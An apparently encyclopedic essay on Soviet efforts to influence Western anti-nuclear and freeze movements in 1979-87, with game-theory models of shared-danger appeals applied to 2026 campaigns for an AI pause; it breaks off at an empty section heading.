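# Soviet influence on Western peace movements and what it implies for AI pause campaigns

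## The missiles, the protests and the accusation

From the late 1970s until 1987, the Soviet Union and NATO were in dispute over nuclear missiles in Europe, and very large numbers of people in Western Europe and the United States joined campaigns against the weapons. The Soviet government encouraged the campaigns against the American missiles, both openly and secretly. Officials, historians and campaigners have argued ever since about how much that encouragement mattered. In 2026, some people began citing it as a warning against campaigns for an AI pause, meaning a halt to or limit on the development of more capable artificial intelligence, by one country or by agreement among several.

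### The missiles and the protests

The dispute began with the SS-20, a Soviet missile on a mobile launcher that could reach any capital in Western Europe but not Washington. The Soviet Union started deploying it in the second half of the 1970s. NATO ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979 and noted that it was more accurate, more mobile and longer-range than earlier Soviet missiles, and that each one carried several warheads (NATO, 1979). NATO had no land-based missiles of similar range in Europe, and the ministers feared a "gap in the spectrum" of nuclear responses open to them. The worry was that if the only answer to an SS-20 was a missile fired from American soil, a president might hesitate to invite retaliation against American cities, and Soviet leaders might count on that hesitation.

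The ministers made two decisions together, which became known as the double-track decision. The United States would deploy 572 single-warhead missiles in Western Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, replacing the older Pershing I-A, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft. It would also offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting land-based missiles of this class, with equal ceilings for both sides and adequate verification. NATO would withdraw 1,000 American warheads from Europe and fit the 572 new ones within the reduced total. The ministers promised to re-examine how many missiles they needed in light of the talks' results.

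This arrangement made public opinion part of the bargaining. The first missiles would not arrive until late 1983, and the countries due to host them (West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands) had elected parliaments that could still refuse them. The Soviet Union could try to negotiate a smaller American deployment by giving up SS-20s, or it could hope that European voters would get the deployment cancelled without any Soviet concession.

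Protest grew quickly. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista (2026), in *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, traces it to several events around the turn of 1980: the NATO decision itself, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later the same month, the return of draft registration in the United States, an American threat to use force in the Persian Gulf, and the leak of a presidential directive with plans for "limited" and regional nuclear war. Europeans could infer that the region might be theirs. By 1981 hundreds of thousands of them were demonstrating against the "Euromissiles", a word that came to cover the SS-20s as well as the Pershings and cruise missiles. Many of the groups were nonaligned, meaning they sided with neither superpower and criticised both.

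The American campaign called for a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. The campaign grew out of a short manifesto by the defence analyst Randall Forsberg. The proposal reached the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980 and, by Evangelista's count, won in 59 of 62 towns. Later referendums covered roughly a third of the American electorate, according to *Freeze AI!* by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026). On 12 June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to New York's Central Park, then the largest protest in the country's history. Whereas the freeze made the same demand of both superpowers, a campaign to keep Pershings or cruise missiles out of a particular European country put its demand to a NATO government, even where the campaigners also wanted the SS-20s gone.

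| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 1977 | The Soviet Union campaigns against the American neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation |
| April 1978 | President Jimmy Carter postpones the neutron bomb |
| 12 December 1979 | NATO decides on 572 missiles and an offer of talks |
| November 1980 | Massachusetts towns vote on the freeze; Ronald Reagan wins the presidency |
| 1981 | Mass demonstrations in Western Europe; missile talks open on 30 November |
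| 12 June 1982 | Freeze march in New York |
| November 1983 | The West German parliament approves deployment, the first missiles arrive and Soviet negotiators walk out |
| 8 December 1987 | The two superpowers sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and agree to destroy missiles of this class |

### The Soviet apparatus

Soviet officials used the term "active measures" for overt and covert operations to influence events and opinion abroad, including propaganda, front organisations and forgeries. Americans who studied these operations defined the term differently. Herbert Romerstein's *The World Peace Council and Soviet "Active Measures"* included open propaganda such as Radio Moscow's broadcasts. The US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) limited the term to deceptive operations and treated propaganda as a separate activity that supported them. Any estimate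 of the scale of active measures therefore depends on which definition its author used. The State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) put NATO's missile deployment first among the targets of these operations.

A front organisation presents itself as independent but takes direction from a state or party. Willi Münzenberg, who built such bodies for the Communist International between the wars, called them "innocents' clubs", and many people joined them in good faith. An agent of influence uses a public position to advance a foreign state's aims while hiding the connection. Soviet officers sometimes got similar results from contacts who did not know whom they were helping. Those contacts were not agents of influence, and neither were campaigners who happened to agree with Moscow about a missile.

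The most important Soviet front was the World Peace Council, founded in 1949 as the World Committee of Partisans for Peace and renamed in 1950. Its first big campaign, the Stockholm Appeal of March 1950, demanded an absolute ban on atomic weapons when the United States was well ahead in them. Romerstein recounts that by November the council claimed 500 million signatures. The State Department traced the council's later moves in a note of April 1982, held in the Reagan Library's *World Peace Council* (1982) folder. France expelled the council from Paris in 1951 for "fifth column activities". It went to Prague and then to Vienna, where the Austrian interior minister banned it in 1957. It stayed there under the legal cover of a new institute until it moved to Helsinki in 1968. By the early 1980s it claimed affiliated peace committees in 135 countries, and its president, Romesh Chandra, sat on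 the politburo of India's pro-Moscow Communist party.

According to the US State Department, the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, set the overall line. The party's International Department, with a staff of about 300, turned the line into campaigns and supervised the front organisations. Service A, a unit of the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate, was mainly responsible for covert work such as forgery. The Soviet Peace Committee, founded in August 1949, ranked below these bodies and acted as the country's official peace movement. It belonged to the World Peace Council and shaped the council's yearly programme. The Soviet Peace Fund, whose chairman was the chess champion Anatoly Karpov, supplied money. Much of it came from "work shifts for peace", in which the staff of a factory or collective farm gave up a day's wages, usually because the authorities had told them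 to. Vitaly Shaposhnikov, a deputy head of the International Department, and Yuri Zhukov, chairman of the Soviet Peace Committee, also sat on the World Peace Council's Presidential Committee, which ran the council between full sessions.

The State Department was a party to the dispute, and its officials marked several of these details as probable or presumed. Other sources also support the main links. Boris Polevoi, Karpov's predecessor at the Peace Fund, wrote in a Soviet magazine in 1980 that the fund regularly helped the leaders of "international democratic organizations", the usual Soviet phrase for the fronts, to stage their events. In 1981 the council applied for a higher consultative status at the United Nations and had to withdraw the application. According to the Reagan Library note, UN member states concluded that it had received large sums from governments and "had gone to great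 lengths to conceal that fact". Hansard (1982) records a British defence minister telling Parliament that the Soviet Union largely financed the council.

The council's conduct fits its chain of command. In June 1981 it gathered some 200 delegates in Stockholm for a conference against the arms race. They discussed the neutron bomb and the new American missiles, condemned NATO's plans and did not mention the SS-20s. This loyalty lost the council support among the Western activists it most needed to win, many of whom held that the two superpowers shared the blame for the arms race. Soviet officials called this the "equal responsibility" thesis and attacked it for years. In 1986 they reorganised the council to mend relations with these activists. When the council met in Copenhagen that October, it adopted no written resolution. The US State Department attributed this to the organisers' fear that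 noncommunist delegates would demand criticism of Soviet policy in the text.

### A ladder of claims

The charge that Moscow was behind the peace movement can mean several things, which range from mild to serious, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Moscow wanted to influence the movements. Internal Soviet decisions can settle this. A catalogue of Communist Party papers, the Bukovsky Archive's *CPSU and Peace Propaganda*, lists a decision of 15 April 1980 on further activities against the deployment of new American missiles in Western Europe.
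2. It made contact. Letters and records of meetings are the evidence here. In December 1983 Zhukov wrote to Bruce Kent of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and invited the group to work with the Soviet side; the letter is in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Soviet Peace Committee (SPC)* collection. It shows what Zhukov wanted, and nothing about how Kent replied.
3. It paid. An investigator has to follow money to a named recipient and find out whether the recipient knew where it came from. A text released by the CIA describes covert support for the West European movement through Communist parties and fronts, alongside open support from the Soviet Peace Fund. Money that reached the World Peace Council had not thereby reached its nonaligned rivals.
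4. It amplified. Amplification means spreading or repeating a message that others began, without controlling them, and the volume and timing of broadcasts, articles and rallies can show it. American officials writing about the neutron bomb campaign of 1977, in a paper now at the Reagan Library, pointed to the "sheer volume" of Soviet and East European coverage.
5. It steered particular groups. For this a critic must show that a group changed its demands or plans at Soviet prompting. The FBI's Edward O'Malley, whose findings appear in Time's *The KGB*, reported that a Communist front, the US Peace Council, was among the organisers of the June 1982 march and had reportedly tried to turn criticism away from the Soviet Union. An attempt of that sort falls short of proof that the other organisers went along.
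6. It controlled the movement. Here the main decisions of the movement as a whole would have to come from Moscow, including decisions that its members disliked. O'Malley did not go so far: the KGB, he said, had not manipulated the American movement "significantly".
7. It changed the outcome. This requires a comparison with what Western governments would have done had the Soviet Union made no effort at all. No document can record that directly.

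The rungs are ordered by seriousness, but a higher one does not always require those below it. A state can amplify a group it has never met, and it might change a government's decision without controlling anyone. Accusers often prove a lower rung but assert a higher one. In a Senate speech preserved at the Reagan Library, one senator called the KGB's involvement in the "so-called peace movement" well documented, but "involvement" could mean anything from an unanswered letter to full command. Whether the danger was real is a separate question, because nuclear war would have been just as destructive even if Soviet officials exploited the fear of it.

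### The realist warning

A realist in this debate holds that rival states must judge any restraint by its effect on their relative power. Some who warned against the peace campaigns on these grounds relied heavily on the claim that Moscow controlled them. Romerstein wrote of "political idiots" lured into the World Peace Council, and thought the true purpose of the fronts was to stab Moscow's enemies in the back when it went to war. A more careful realist doesn't need to claim Soviet control. Even if every Western campaigner was sincere, took no Soviet money and feared a real danger, only Western governments had to listen to the appeal for restraint. A Dutch or West German cabinet could fall over missiles, while Soviet leaders faced no free elections. Their official Peace Committee never criticised Soviet policy and often defended the imprisonment of independent peace activists. Pressure to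 hold back therefore fell almost entirely on the West.

Timing added to the imbalance. In 1981 the Soviet Union had already deployed SS-20s, but NATO had not yet deployed the new American missiles, so a halt to further deployment would have left the SS-20s in place and NATO without an answer to them. Soviet leaders who understood this had good reason to concede little in the talks and to spend modestly on keeping the protests large. On this argument, Moscow could add what support it could and wait, without having to run the movement. The more sincere and independent the campaigners were, the better they would have served Moscow's purpose, because Western voters would trust them.

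The warning returned in 2026 because campaigners for an AI freeze took the nuclear freeze as their model. Lovely urged them in September to learn from it, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called supporters out on 20 October. On 1 December the conservative writer Noah Rothman (2026) replied in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* by quoting the columnist Charles Krauthammer's old verdict on the original freeze, "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

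## The theory: when an appeal to shared danger helps a rival

A shared-danger appeal is a public argument that rivals should restrain themselves because a threat endangers them all. Realists who warn against such appeals argue that hostile states care about relative gains, so what one side has matters only in comparison with what the other has. They also argue that only an open society has a public that can force its government to act, that a freeze locks in any existing imbalance, and that a closed society can keep building in secret. If all of this is true, an appeal addressed to both sides will restrain only the open society.

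### The realist premises

The strategist Colin Gray defended the premise about relative gains for most of his career. In a September 1982 essay, reprinted in his *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), he argued that political antagonism drove the Soviet-American arms race. He thought Soviet leaders would seek as much of a military advantage as their competitors allowed, because a more favourable balance gave them more freedom of action. In his view, the strategic arms talks of the 1970s could "only ratify what is", because they recorded a balance that each side's weapons programmes had already produced.

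Gray turned this into a general rule in *House of Cards* (1992), a history of arms limitation in the twentieth century. According to LibraryCat's description of the book, he called the rule the Arms Control Paradox, meaning that the more states want to fight each other, the less interest they take in limiting their arms. In Sibylle Bauer's shorter version, arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when they can get it. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) illustrates the "unnecessary" half with Britain and France, with which the United States neither wants nor needs such treaties. He applies the "impossible" half to Russia and China, and Dodge and Hochberg (2026) extend that half to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

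Gray discussed the difference between open and closed societies in April 1983, in comments on a draft letter about nuclear weapons by America's Catholic bishops. He wrote that the Soviet Union found these weapons ideal for intimidating Western democracies, where the general public is "a genuine player in policy decisions". He thought this was one of the better arguments for American nuclear superiority, since the country might need a military advantage to compensate for its open politics. A contributor to Partisan Review (1983) similarly argued that the Russians hoped to use the missiles in Europe to achieve political objectives without going to war.

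People on the other side of the argument also believed that the public could move Western governments. The Federation of American Scientists thought the freeze campaign might become a "nuclear right to life movement" that punished unhelpful legislators at the polls. Miller, in *The Freeze Debate Heats Up*, wrote that public pressure might push the White House into strategic arms talks before it was ready, just as antinuclear feeling in Europe had forced it to act in November 1981. Some freeze advocates hoped that a home-grown Soviet peace movement would put similar pressure on the Kremlin. Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) did not find that hope credible, and pointed out that the KGB had suppressed a grass-roots peace group that tried to organise in Moscow that spring.

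The libertarian magazine also argued that a freeze would preserve an imbalance even if both sides stopped and each could verify that the other had. The United States would give up the MX missile, new Trident submarines, the B-1 and Stealth bombers and its cruise missiles. The Soviet Union would also produce nothing new, but the freeze would lock in a decade of change in its favour. Barlow made the same objection to Congress in *A Freeze Makes No Sense*, on behalf of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

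This premise is weaker than it looks because experts disagreed about how to measure the balance and how much it mattered. Gray himself called the balance "notoriously difficult to measure" and admitted that his belief in American inferiority rested on soft reasoning. The Christian Science Monitor's *The best point about the freeze* (1982) argued that the superpowers had over 15,000 strategic warheads between them and that several thousand more or fewer would hardly affect world peace. The type of weapon mattered more. Counterforce weapons, which are accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, give both governments a reason to shoot first in a crisis, and a freeze would check them. *Reason* argued for more accurate warheads, which it said could be smaller and would kill fewer bystanders. Whether a freeze locked in a disadvantage or removed a danger therefore depended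 on what one thought the weapons were for.

Gray worried that a country without nuclear weapons could be blackmailed by any power that had cheated by hiding a handful. *Reason* doubted that the United States could detect the secret production of 20-foot cruise missiles without full-time access to the whole Soviet Union, whereas a free press would easily hold Washington to the agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which Gray co-founded, adds that cheating may go unpunished because officials who have come to value negotiations for their own sake are reluctant to endanger them by calling out violations.

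How much cheating a country could hide depended on what the treaty limited. According to the Texas Observer (1982), American intelligence on Soviet production facilities was very detailed, and satellites, radar and seismic stations could verify much of a freeze. Experts disagreed about particular items, and Steven Baker, an arms control specialist at the University of Texas, questioned whether anyone could verify a halt to warhead production.

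### Krauthammer's argument about leverage

The columnist Charles Krauthammer, whose verdict on the freeze Rothman revived in 2026, argued in 1982 that the freeze would fail by its own standards. According to a review of his essays in Partisan Review (1986), he granted that millions of Americans had a laudable concern, but regarded the freeze as a sentiment rather than a plan. He thought it would weaken deterrence when it was meant to make people safer, and delay arms control when it was meant to bring quick action. It also sought real reductions, but in his view it "removes any leverage we might have to bring them about".

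Applied to the missiles in Europe, the argument is that Soviet negotiators would not give up SS-20s to stop a Western deployment that Western voters had already cancelled. If so, a one-sided appeal would make the rival less likely to show restraint later.

Krauthammer did not dispute that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. He shared the campaigners' aim of survival but thought deterrence was a better way to achieve it, and he argued that anyone who rejected a system that had kept the peace for so long owed the public an effective alternative. Gray had made the same demand of the Catholic bishops, who, he argued, described a better world but had no plausible account of how to get there safely. This is a fair demand to make of any campaign, and of deterrence too, since its record of several decades cannot show that it will hold for several more.

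### Jervis and the security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) started from the realist premise that no authority can make states keep their promises, but drew a less gloomy conclusion from it. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. They arm in response, and the first state takes this as proof of bad intentions. Because of this problem, which Jervis called the security dilemma, two governments that both want only to keep what they have can still end up in an arms race or a war.

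He explained it with two games. In Rousseau's Stag Hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, which is everyone's first choice. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts his companions has reason to leave first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Defection is the only rational choice if they play once, but cooperation becomes possible over repeated rounds.

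Officials can persuade themselves that they are in the harsher game. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither country would build.

According to Jervis, rivals are more likely to cooperate when mutual restraint benefits them more, when racing benefits them less, and when each has better reason to expect restraint from the other. The most important factor is how much a state would lose if its rival exploited its restraint. A state that can withstand being cheated for a while can hold back first and see what its rival does. Inspection helps by giving warning. Breaking a large bargain into small steps also helps, because a side that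 cheats at any one step gains little and puts the rest at risk. A critic of a treaty therefore has to show that the rival could cheat and gain a serious advantage before anyone notices.

As the Cold War ended, Jervis contradicted Gray's paradox in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. He argued that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common, because both can lose a war, in that both would have preferred another outcome. Even in the Second World War, the two sides refrained from using poison gas. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* adds that efforts at restraint can improve political relations, so governments need not wait for good relations before they start.

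Jervis conceded much of the case made by Gray's side. A government too alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as Britain did with Hitler. Jervis also thought it was no accident that arms control made unprecedented progress just as the Soviet system liberalised, which is roughly what Gray's theory would predict. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can prove its peaceful motives without endangering itself only if offensive and defensive weapons are easy to tell apart and neither kind has the advantage.

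Jervis also warned that if both sides regard a mutual race as the worst possible outcome, the game changes to Chicken. A player who expects the other to race then has to give way, because a mutual race would be even worse than being exploited. The player who seems more willing to risk disaster can demand concessions, so shared danger can become what Jervis called a "basis for exploitation". If campaigners convince only one of the two governments that disaster is close, they may help the other extract concessions from it.

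### Putnam's two levels

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, gives reasons to doubt that domestic pressure is purely a weakness, as the premise about open societies assumes. He described international bargaining as a two-level game, in which leaders negotiate with foreign governments while also needing the consent of people at home. A leader's win-set is the set of agreements that those people would accept, and two countries can make a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

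A large win-set makes agreement more likely but weakens the negotiator, because the other side knows he can sell poor terms at home. A small one can help him, since a negotiator whose parliament will reject any treaty without inspections can truthfully say that he has no authority to sign one. Two equally large protest movements can therefore have opposite effects. If the public will welcome any halt, the rival can offer very little, but if it insists on equal limits and verification, it rules out the deals that realists fear most. Protesters can also weaken their negotiators by making failed talks worse for their own side, for example by blocking a deployment that would otherwise follow.

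Putnam's framework also weakens the contrast between open and closed societies. Before the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina, then a military dictatorship, negotiated several tentative agreements that failed for lack of domestic support. A government that faces no free elections may still need the consent of generals, ministries or a ruling party, and some of these may want restraint for their own reasons. Putnam's opening example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where leaders could agree partly because a faction inside each government already favoured what the other governments were asking for. An appeal that reached such a faction in a rival state would help both sides, but reaching it would be much harder than reaching Western voters, who can read the appeal in a newspaper and act on it at the next election.

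### A worked example

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Two states, home and its rival, each choose once whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing the other's choice. Home's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Home restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Home races | 4 | 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since home does better by racing whatever the rival does. Suppose that each side has a 0.2 chance of restraint. To get home's expected payoff, multiply each payoff by the chance of that outcome and add up the results:

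(0.2 × 0.2 × 3) + (0.2 × 0.8 × 0) + (0.8 × 0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 0.8 × 1) = 1.40

Now a shared-danger appeal raises home's chance of restraint to 0.5 and leaves the rival's at 0.2:

(0.5 × 0.2 × 3) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 4) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 1) = 1.10

The realist is right in this case, because home loses 0.30 and the rival gains 0.90 if its payoffs mirror home's. For home to break even, the appeal must also raise the rival's chance of restraint from 0.2 to 0.3. If the rival instead sees less need to bargain, as Krauthammer feared, and its chance of restraint falls to 0.1, home's expected payoff falls to 0.80.

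Gray's 1982 essay offers the best reason for holding the rival's chance fixed. He argued that Soviet weapons programmes followed five-year plans and their own momentum, growing by roughly 4 percent a year, and were little affected by particular American weapons. He quoted Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, who had observed that Soviet defence budgets rose whether American ones rose or fell. But the same evidence counts against the idea that Western restraint encouraged the Soviet Union to speed up, which Gray said lacked support. He also expected Soviet leaders to respond eventually to large shifts in American spending, so even in his account the rival's chance was not completely fixed.

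If only the payoff from a mutual race changes, from 1 to −4, to represent a race that ends in catastrophe, the same one-sided appeal helps home, raising its expected payoff from −1.80 to −0.90. The game is now Chicken, and home's extra restraint mostly replaces mutual races with races that the rival runs alone, which leave home with 0 instead of −4. At these odds, the appeal helps whenever a mutual race is worth less than −0.25, which is only slightly worse than being left behind.

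Some dangers may arise even if only one side races. If any racing brings −4 to everyone, the appeal raises home's payoff from −3.72 to −3.30. The gain is small because the rival will probably race anyway. If the rival were certain to race, the appeal would gain nothing, since home would get −4 whatever it did. Someone who believes in such a danger has the strongest reason to want the appeal to reach the rival too.

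| Assumption about racing | Home, before and after | Rival, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A mutual race is tolerable | 1.40 → 1.10 | 1.40 → 2.30 |
| A mutual race is a catastrophe | −1.80 → −0.90 | −1.80 → 0.30 |
| Any race is a catastrophe for everyone | −3.72 → −3.30 | −3.72 → −3.30 |

The realist warning therefore depends on how bad the shared danger is and on whether one racer is enough to cause it. A strict believer in relative gains could still object in the middle case, where the rival finishes 1.20 ahead, the same lead as when a mutual race is tolerable. For that objection to hold, Home would have to mind each point of the rival's lead as much as losing more than three-quarters of a point of its own.

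A second, stronger objection is that the middle case assumes being left behind is much better than catastrophe. Believers in deterrence often deny this because they think weakness invites attack or subjugation. If home's payoff for restraining alone is −6 and a mutual race still brings −4, the appeal again does harm, lowering home's expected payoff from −2.76 to −3.30. Much of the quarrel between Gray and the freeze campaigners is over the payoff for restraining alone. Jervis set out the historical version of this dispute by contrasting 1914, when on one common reading threats and insecurity helped cause war, with 1939, when conciliation helped cause it.

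Assuming that the two sides choose independently understates the case for a mutual halt. Under a working agreement, home restrains itself only if the rival does. Suppose an appeal raises the chance of such joint restraint from 0.2 to 0.5, and both sides race otherwise. Home's expected payoff then rises from 1.40 to 2.00, even with the original payoffs. To object, the realist has to argue that the rival would cheat, or that public pressure would make home's government stop before the rival had agreed to anything.

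### What a rival's support proves

The rival gains from the appeal in all three cases in the table, so it has a motive to amplify the message whether home stands to lose or benefit. Home therefore cannot infer from the amplification which case it is in. Amplification is some evidence that the rival expects to gain from home's restraint, but much weaker evidence that home will lose by it.

A rival's decision to spread a warning is also weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, the new odds that a claim is true equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio: the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a danger is real, then learns that a rival state is spreading the warning.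 The rival wants the voter's country to hold back, so it would spread a useful warning 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger were real. The ratio is 1, so the voter should still put the chance at 30 percent.

A rival may not be exactly as likely to spread a true warning as a false one. If it knew the danger was real, it might hesitate to publicise it for fear that its own people would start asking questions. If it would spread a true warning 80 percent of the time and a false one 90 percent of the time, the voter's estimate that the danger is real falls from 30 percent to about 28. But the rival might be keener to spread a true warning, because it is frightened too. Reversing the two figures raises the voter's estimate to about 33 percent. Either way the change is small, and the voter can't easily know which way it should go.

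*Reason* magazine reached the same conclusion in 1982 without using any arithmetic. Some conservatives were emphasizing that the leaders of the freeze campaign included leftists and communists. The magazine opposed the freeze but dismissed this objection, arguing that the merits of a proposal have nothing to do with who supports it.

A voter does have reason to be careful, because a rival may amplify an opinion or invent evidence for it. Amplification can make an opinion look more widely held than it is, so a hundred copies of one article should count as one article. A voter who learns that a foreign intelligence service forged a report about fallout should go back to whatever she believed before she read it, but the forgery gives her no reason to think that fallout is harmless.

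## What Western governments found at the time

Between 1981 and 1987, American officials told Congress and the public a good deal about Soviet dealings with the peace movements, and several European governments expelled Soviet officials over those dealings. The American officials agreed with one another more than the politicians who quoted them did. Much of the public argument was about how much to conclude from the same facts.

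### Early reports on the money

In May and June 1982, State Department analysts circulated two reports that are now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 05/01/1982-07/13/1982* (1982) folder. One was about the Soviet Peace Committee and the Soviet Peace Fund. It drew on an interview that Vadim Zagladin, first deputy head of the International Department, had given to a Vienna newspaper. Asked what happened to the wages Soviet workers gave up for the fund, Zagladin mentioned Western "peace committees for European security", which were printing newspapers. He added that the money also paid for Soviet participants in demonstrations in Vienna, Amsterdam and Brussels.

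This is good evidence of payment, since a senior Soviet official volunteered it. But the analysts overstated it when they wrote in their summary that Zagladin had acknowledged funding the World Peace Council's Western affiliates. He had named a different set of committees, although at least 16 of them shared members with the council's national branches. The analysts labelled their diagram of the council's funding "probable" and admitted they did not know exactly how money reached the other committees. They believed the recipients spent the money on newspaper advertisements, mimeograph machines and travel to council events. All the recipients they identified were pro-Soviet organizations.

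In the other report, analysts concluded that East German leader Erich Honecker's praise for the West European protests had backfired. Young East Germans who followed the protests on West German television started a movement of their own, which criticised Eastern weapons as well as Western ones. In February 1982 some 1,500 of them marched through Dresden without permission. The following month the government warned that anyone who kept wearing their "Swords into Plowshares" badge could be expelled from school or an apprenticeship.

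### The hearings of July 1982

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence held closed hearings on Soviet active measures on 13 and 14 July 1982. The witnesses included John McMahon, the deputy director of central intelligence, and Edward O'Malley, who ran the FBI's intelligence division. According to a newsletter in the Reagan Library, the committee released an edited record on 10 December. White House staff copied long extracts from O'Malley's testimony into a memorandum, which is now in the Reagan Library folder *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 11/01/1982-12/31/1982* (1982). The Wall Street Journal quoted other extracts. The table sorts O'Malley's main statements by the claim each one bears on.

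| Claim | What O'Malley told the committee |
|---|---|
| Moscow wanted influence | The American peace movement was a primary focus of the KGB, which wanted to know its slogans, its plans and its links with European groups |
| It made contact | KGB officers asked contacts in the movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets |
| It paid | The KGB secretly passed money to the Communist Party of the United States |
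| It amplified | Moscow used the party to campaign against the neutron bomb and NATO's new missiles |
| It steered particular groups | Party members held the key posts in the US Peace Council, which helped to plan the June 1982 march |
| It changed the outcome | He would not credit Communist groups with the march's large turnout |

O'Malley's evidence was strongest on the party and its fronts. On the wider movement, he mostly described what KGB officers had asked their contacts to do. A request to hand out leaflets is an attempt at influence, but to know whether it made a difference, we would need to know whether the contact agreed and whether he would have handed them out anyway.

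In a letter to local Communist Party clubs, held in the Reagan Library folder *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 08/21/1982-08/31/1982* (1982), party organisers reported that about 100 organisations had formed a coalition to stage the June march, and asked every club to bring in at least one more. They also recommended collecting signatures for the freeze, which they described as a movement already spreading across the country. The party was trying to enlarge campaigns that had plenty of other members. Its organisers also worried that the coalition was having trouble staying united, which suggests that they did not control it.

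### Barron's article and Reagan's accusation

Before the committee published anything, a more dramatic version of the charge had reached many readers. John Barron, a senior editor at Reader's Digest, had written a bestselling book on the KGB. In *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* (1982), he argued that the KGB had led millions of patriotic people to make common cause with the Soviet Union. He traced the freeze to a speech by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, on 23 February 1981. Less than a month later, the American freeze campaign held its first national strategy conference at Georgetown University in Washington. Barron named two Soviet guests among the 275 to 300 people there. One was Yuri Kapralov, an embassy official who sat on a panel and mingled with the delegates. Barron identified him as a KGB officer and concluded that the KGB had "helped organize and inaugurate" the American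 campaign.

The dates weaken Barron's case. Voters in western Massachusetts had backed the freeze in November 1980, three months before Brezhnev's speech, and Barron himself wrote that an American coalition had proposed the idea two years before the campaign took off. Kapralov's attendance shows that there was contact, and perhaps that he tried to influence the delegates, but not that he shaped their plans.

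Barron relied on Stanislav Levchenko for his general account of KGB methods. Levchenko had handled active measures in Tokyo and also gave a statement to the House committee. He could explain how the KGB usually worked, but he defected in late 1979, before the freeze campaign got going, and had no inside knowledge of what Soviet officers did about it.

Barron's material on European expulsions was more solid. Norway expelled a KGB officer in November 1981 for offering people bribes to write to newspapers against NATO and its missiles. The Dutch had expelled Vadim Leonov, a KGB officer posing as a journalist, that April. Leonov had drunkenly told a Dutch counterintelligence source that he could put 50,000 demonstrators on the streets within a week by sending one message through his channels. But an intelligence officer has an obvious motive to take credit for a popular protest, so his boast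 is weak evidence of why the demonstrators came.

Reagan made the accusation himself that autumn. In an October speech in Columbus, Ohio, he said the freeze movement had been inspired by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating honest people. When reporters asked whom he meant, he said he did not have any Americans in mind. At a press conference on 11 November, a reporter asked whether he had evidence of foreign involvement. Reagan said there was plenty and that the press had published some of it. He did not name the publications, but Barron's article had appeared weeks earlier.

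Reagan stressed that the overwhelming majority of the movement's supporters were sincere, but he also said that foreign agents had gone to "help instigate and help create and keep such a movement going". This went much further than claiming that Soviet agents had contacted or paid activists, because it meant that the agents were partly responsible for the movement's existence. Reagan declined to give details, saying that he did not discuss intelligence matters.

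### One record, two readings

When the committee released its record in December, its chairman, the Massachusetts Democrat Edward Boland, said the hearings had produced "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate the nuclear freeze movement". The Wall Street Journal answered him in a 20 December editorial, held in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983) folder. The editors had read all 337 pages and suggested that Boland do the same. They quoted O'Malley on the US Peace Council's and the Communist Party's part in planning the June march. O'Malley had refused to credit Communists with the turnout, but the editors said that even the movement's severest critics had never alleged that Communists were responsible for it. Yet less than six weeks earlier, Reagan had said that foreign agents helped to create the movement and keep it going.

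The editors added that they had watched the march and seen no signs or banners against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. They suspected that Communists in the coalition had turned attention away from the Soviet Union. They may have been right, since O'Malley had reported an attempt to do that. But Americans marching in New York had good reason to address their own government, which they could vote out, and the freeze they demanded would have applied to both superpowers. The editors allowed that their case might not meet Boland's definition of "manipulating" the movement, but said it met theirs. Neither side had rejected O'Malley's testimony, and they were now arguing about what "manipulating" meant.

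The White House saw the record as a vindication. On 4 January 1983, Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff wrote a memorandum for a presidential press conference. He advised Reagan to say no more on the subject than he already had. In case a reporter raised it, he attached a talking point to show that the committee's report supported the president's "careful and limited statement that there is influence". The talking point was more modest than that statement and referred only to Soviet "attempts to influence the peace movement".

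O'Malley's testimony supported that last version but not what Reagan had said in November. In less than two months, Reagan's staff had narrowed the claim from who created the movement to what Moscow had tried to do. The talking point quoted O'Malley on the KGB's instructions to its contacts but left out his remark about the turnout. William Clark, the national security adviser, included that qualification in a longer memorandum to Reagan on 8 January.

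### The FBI's answer
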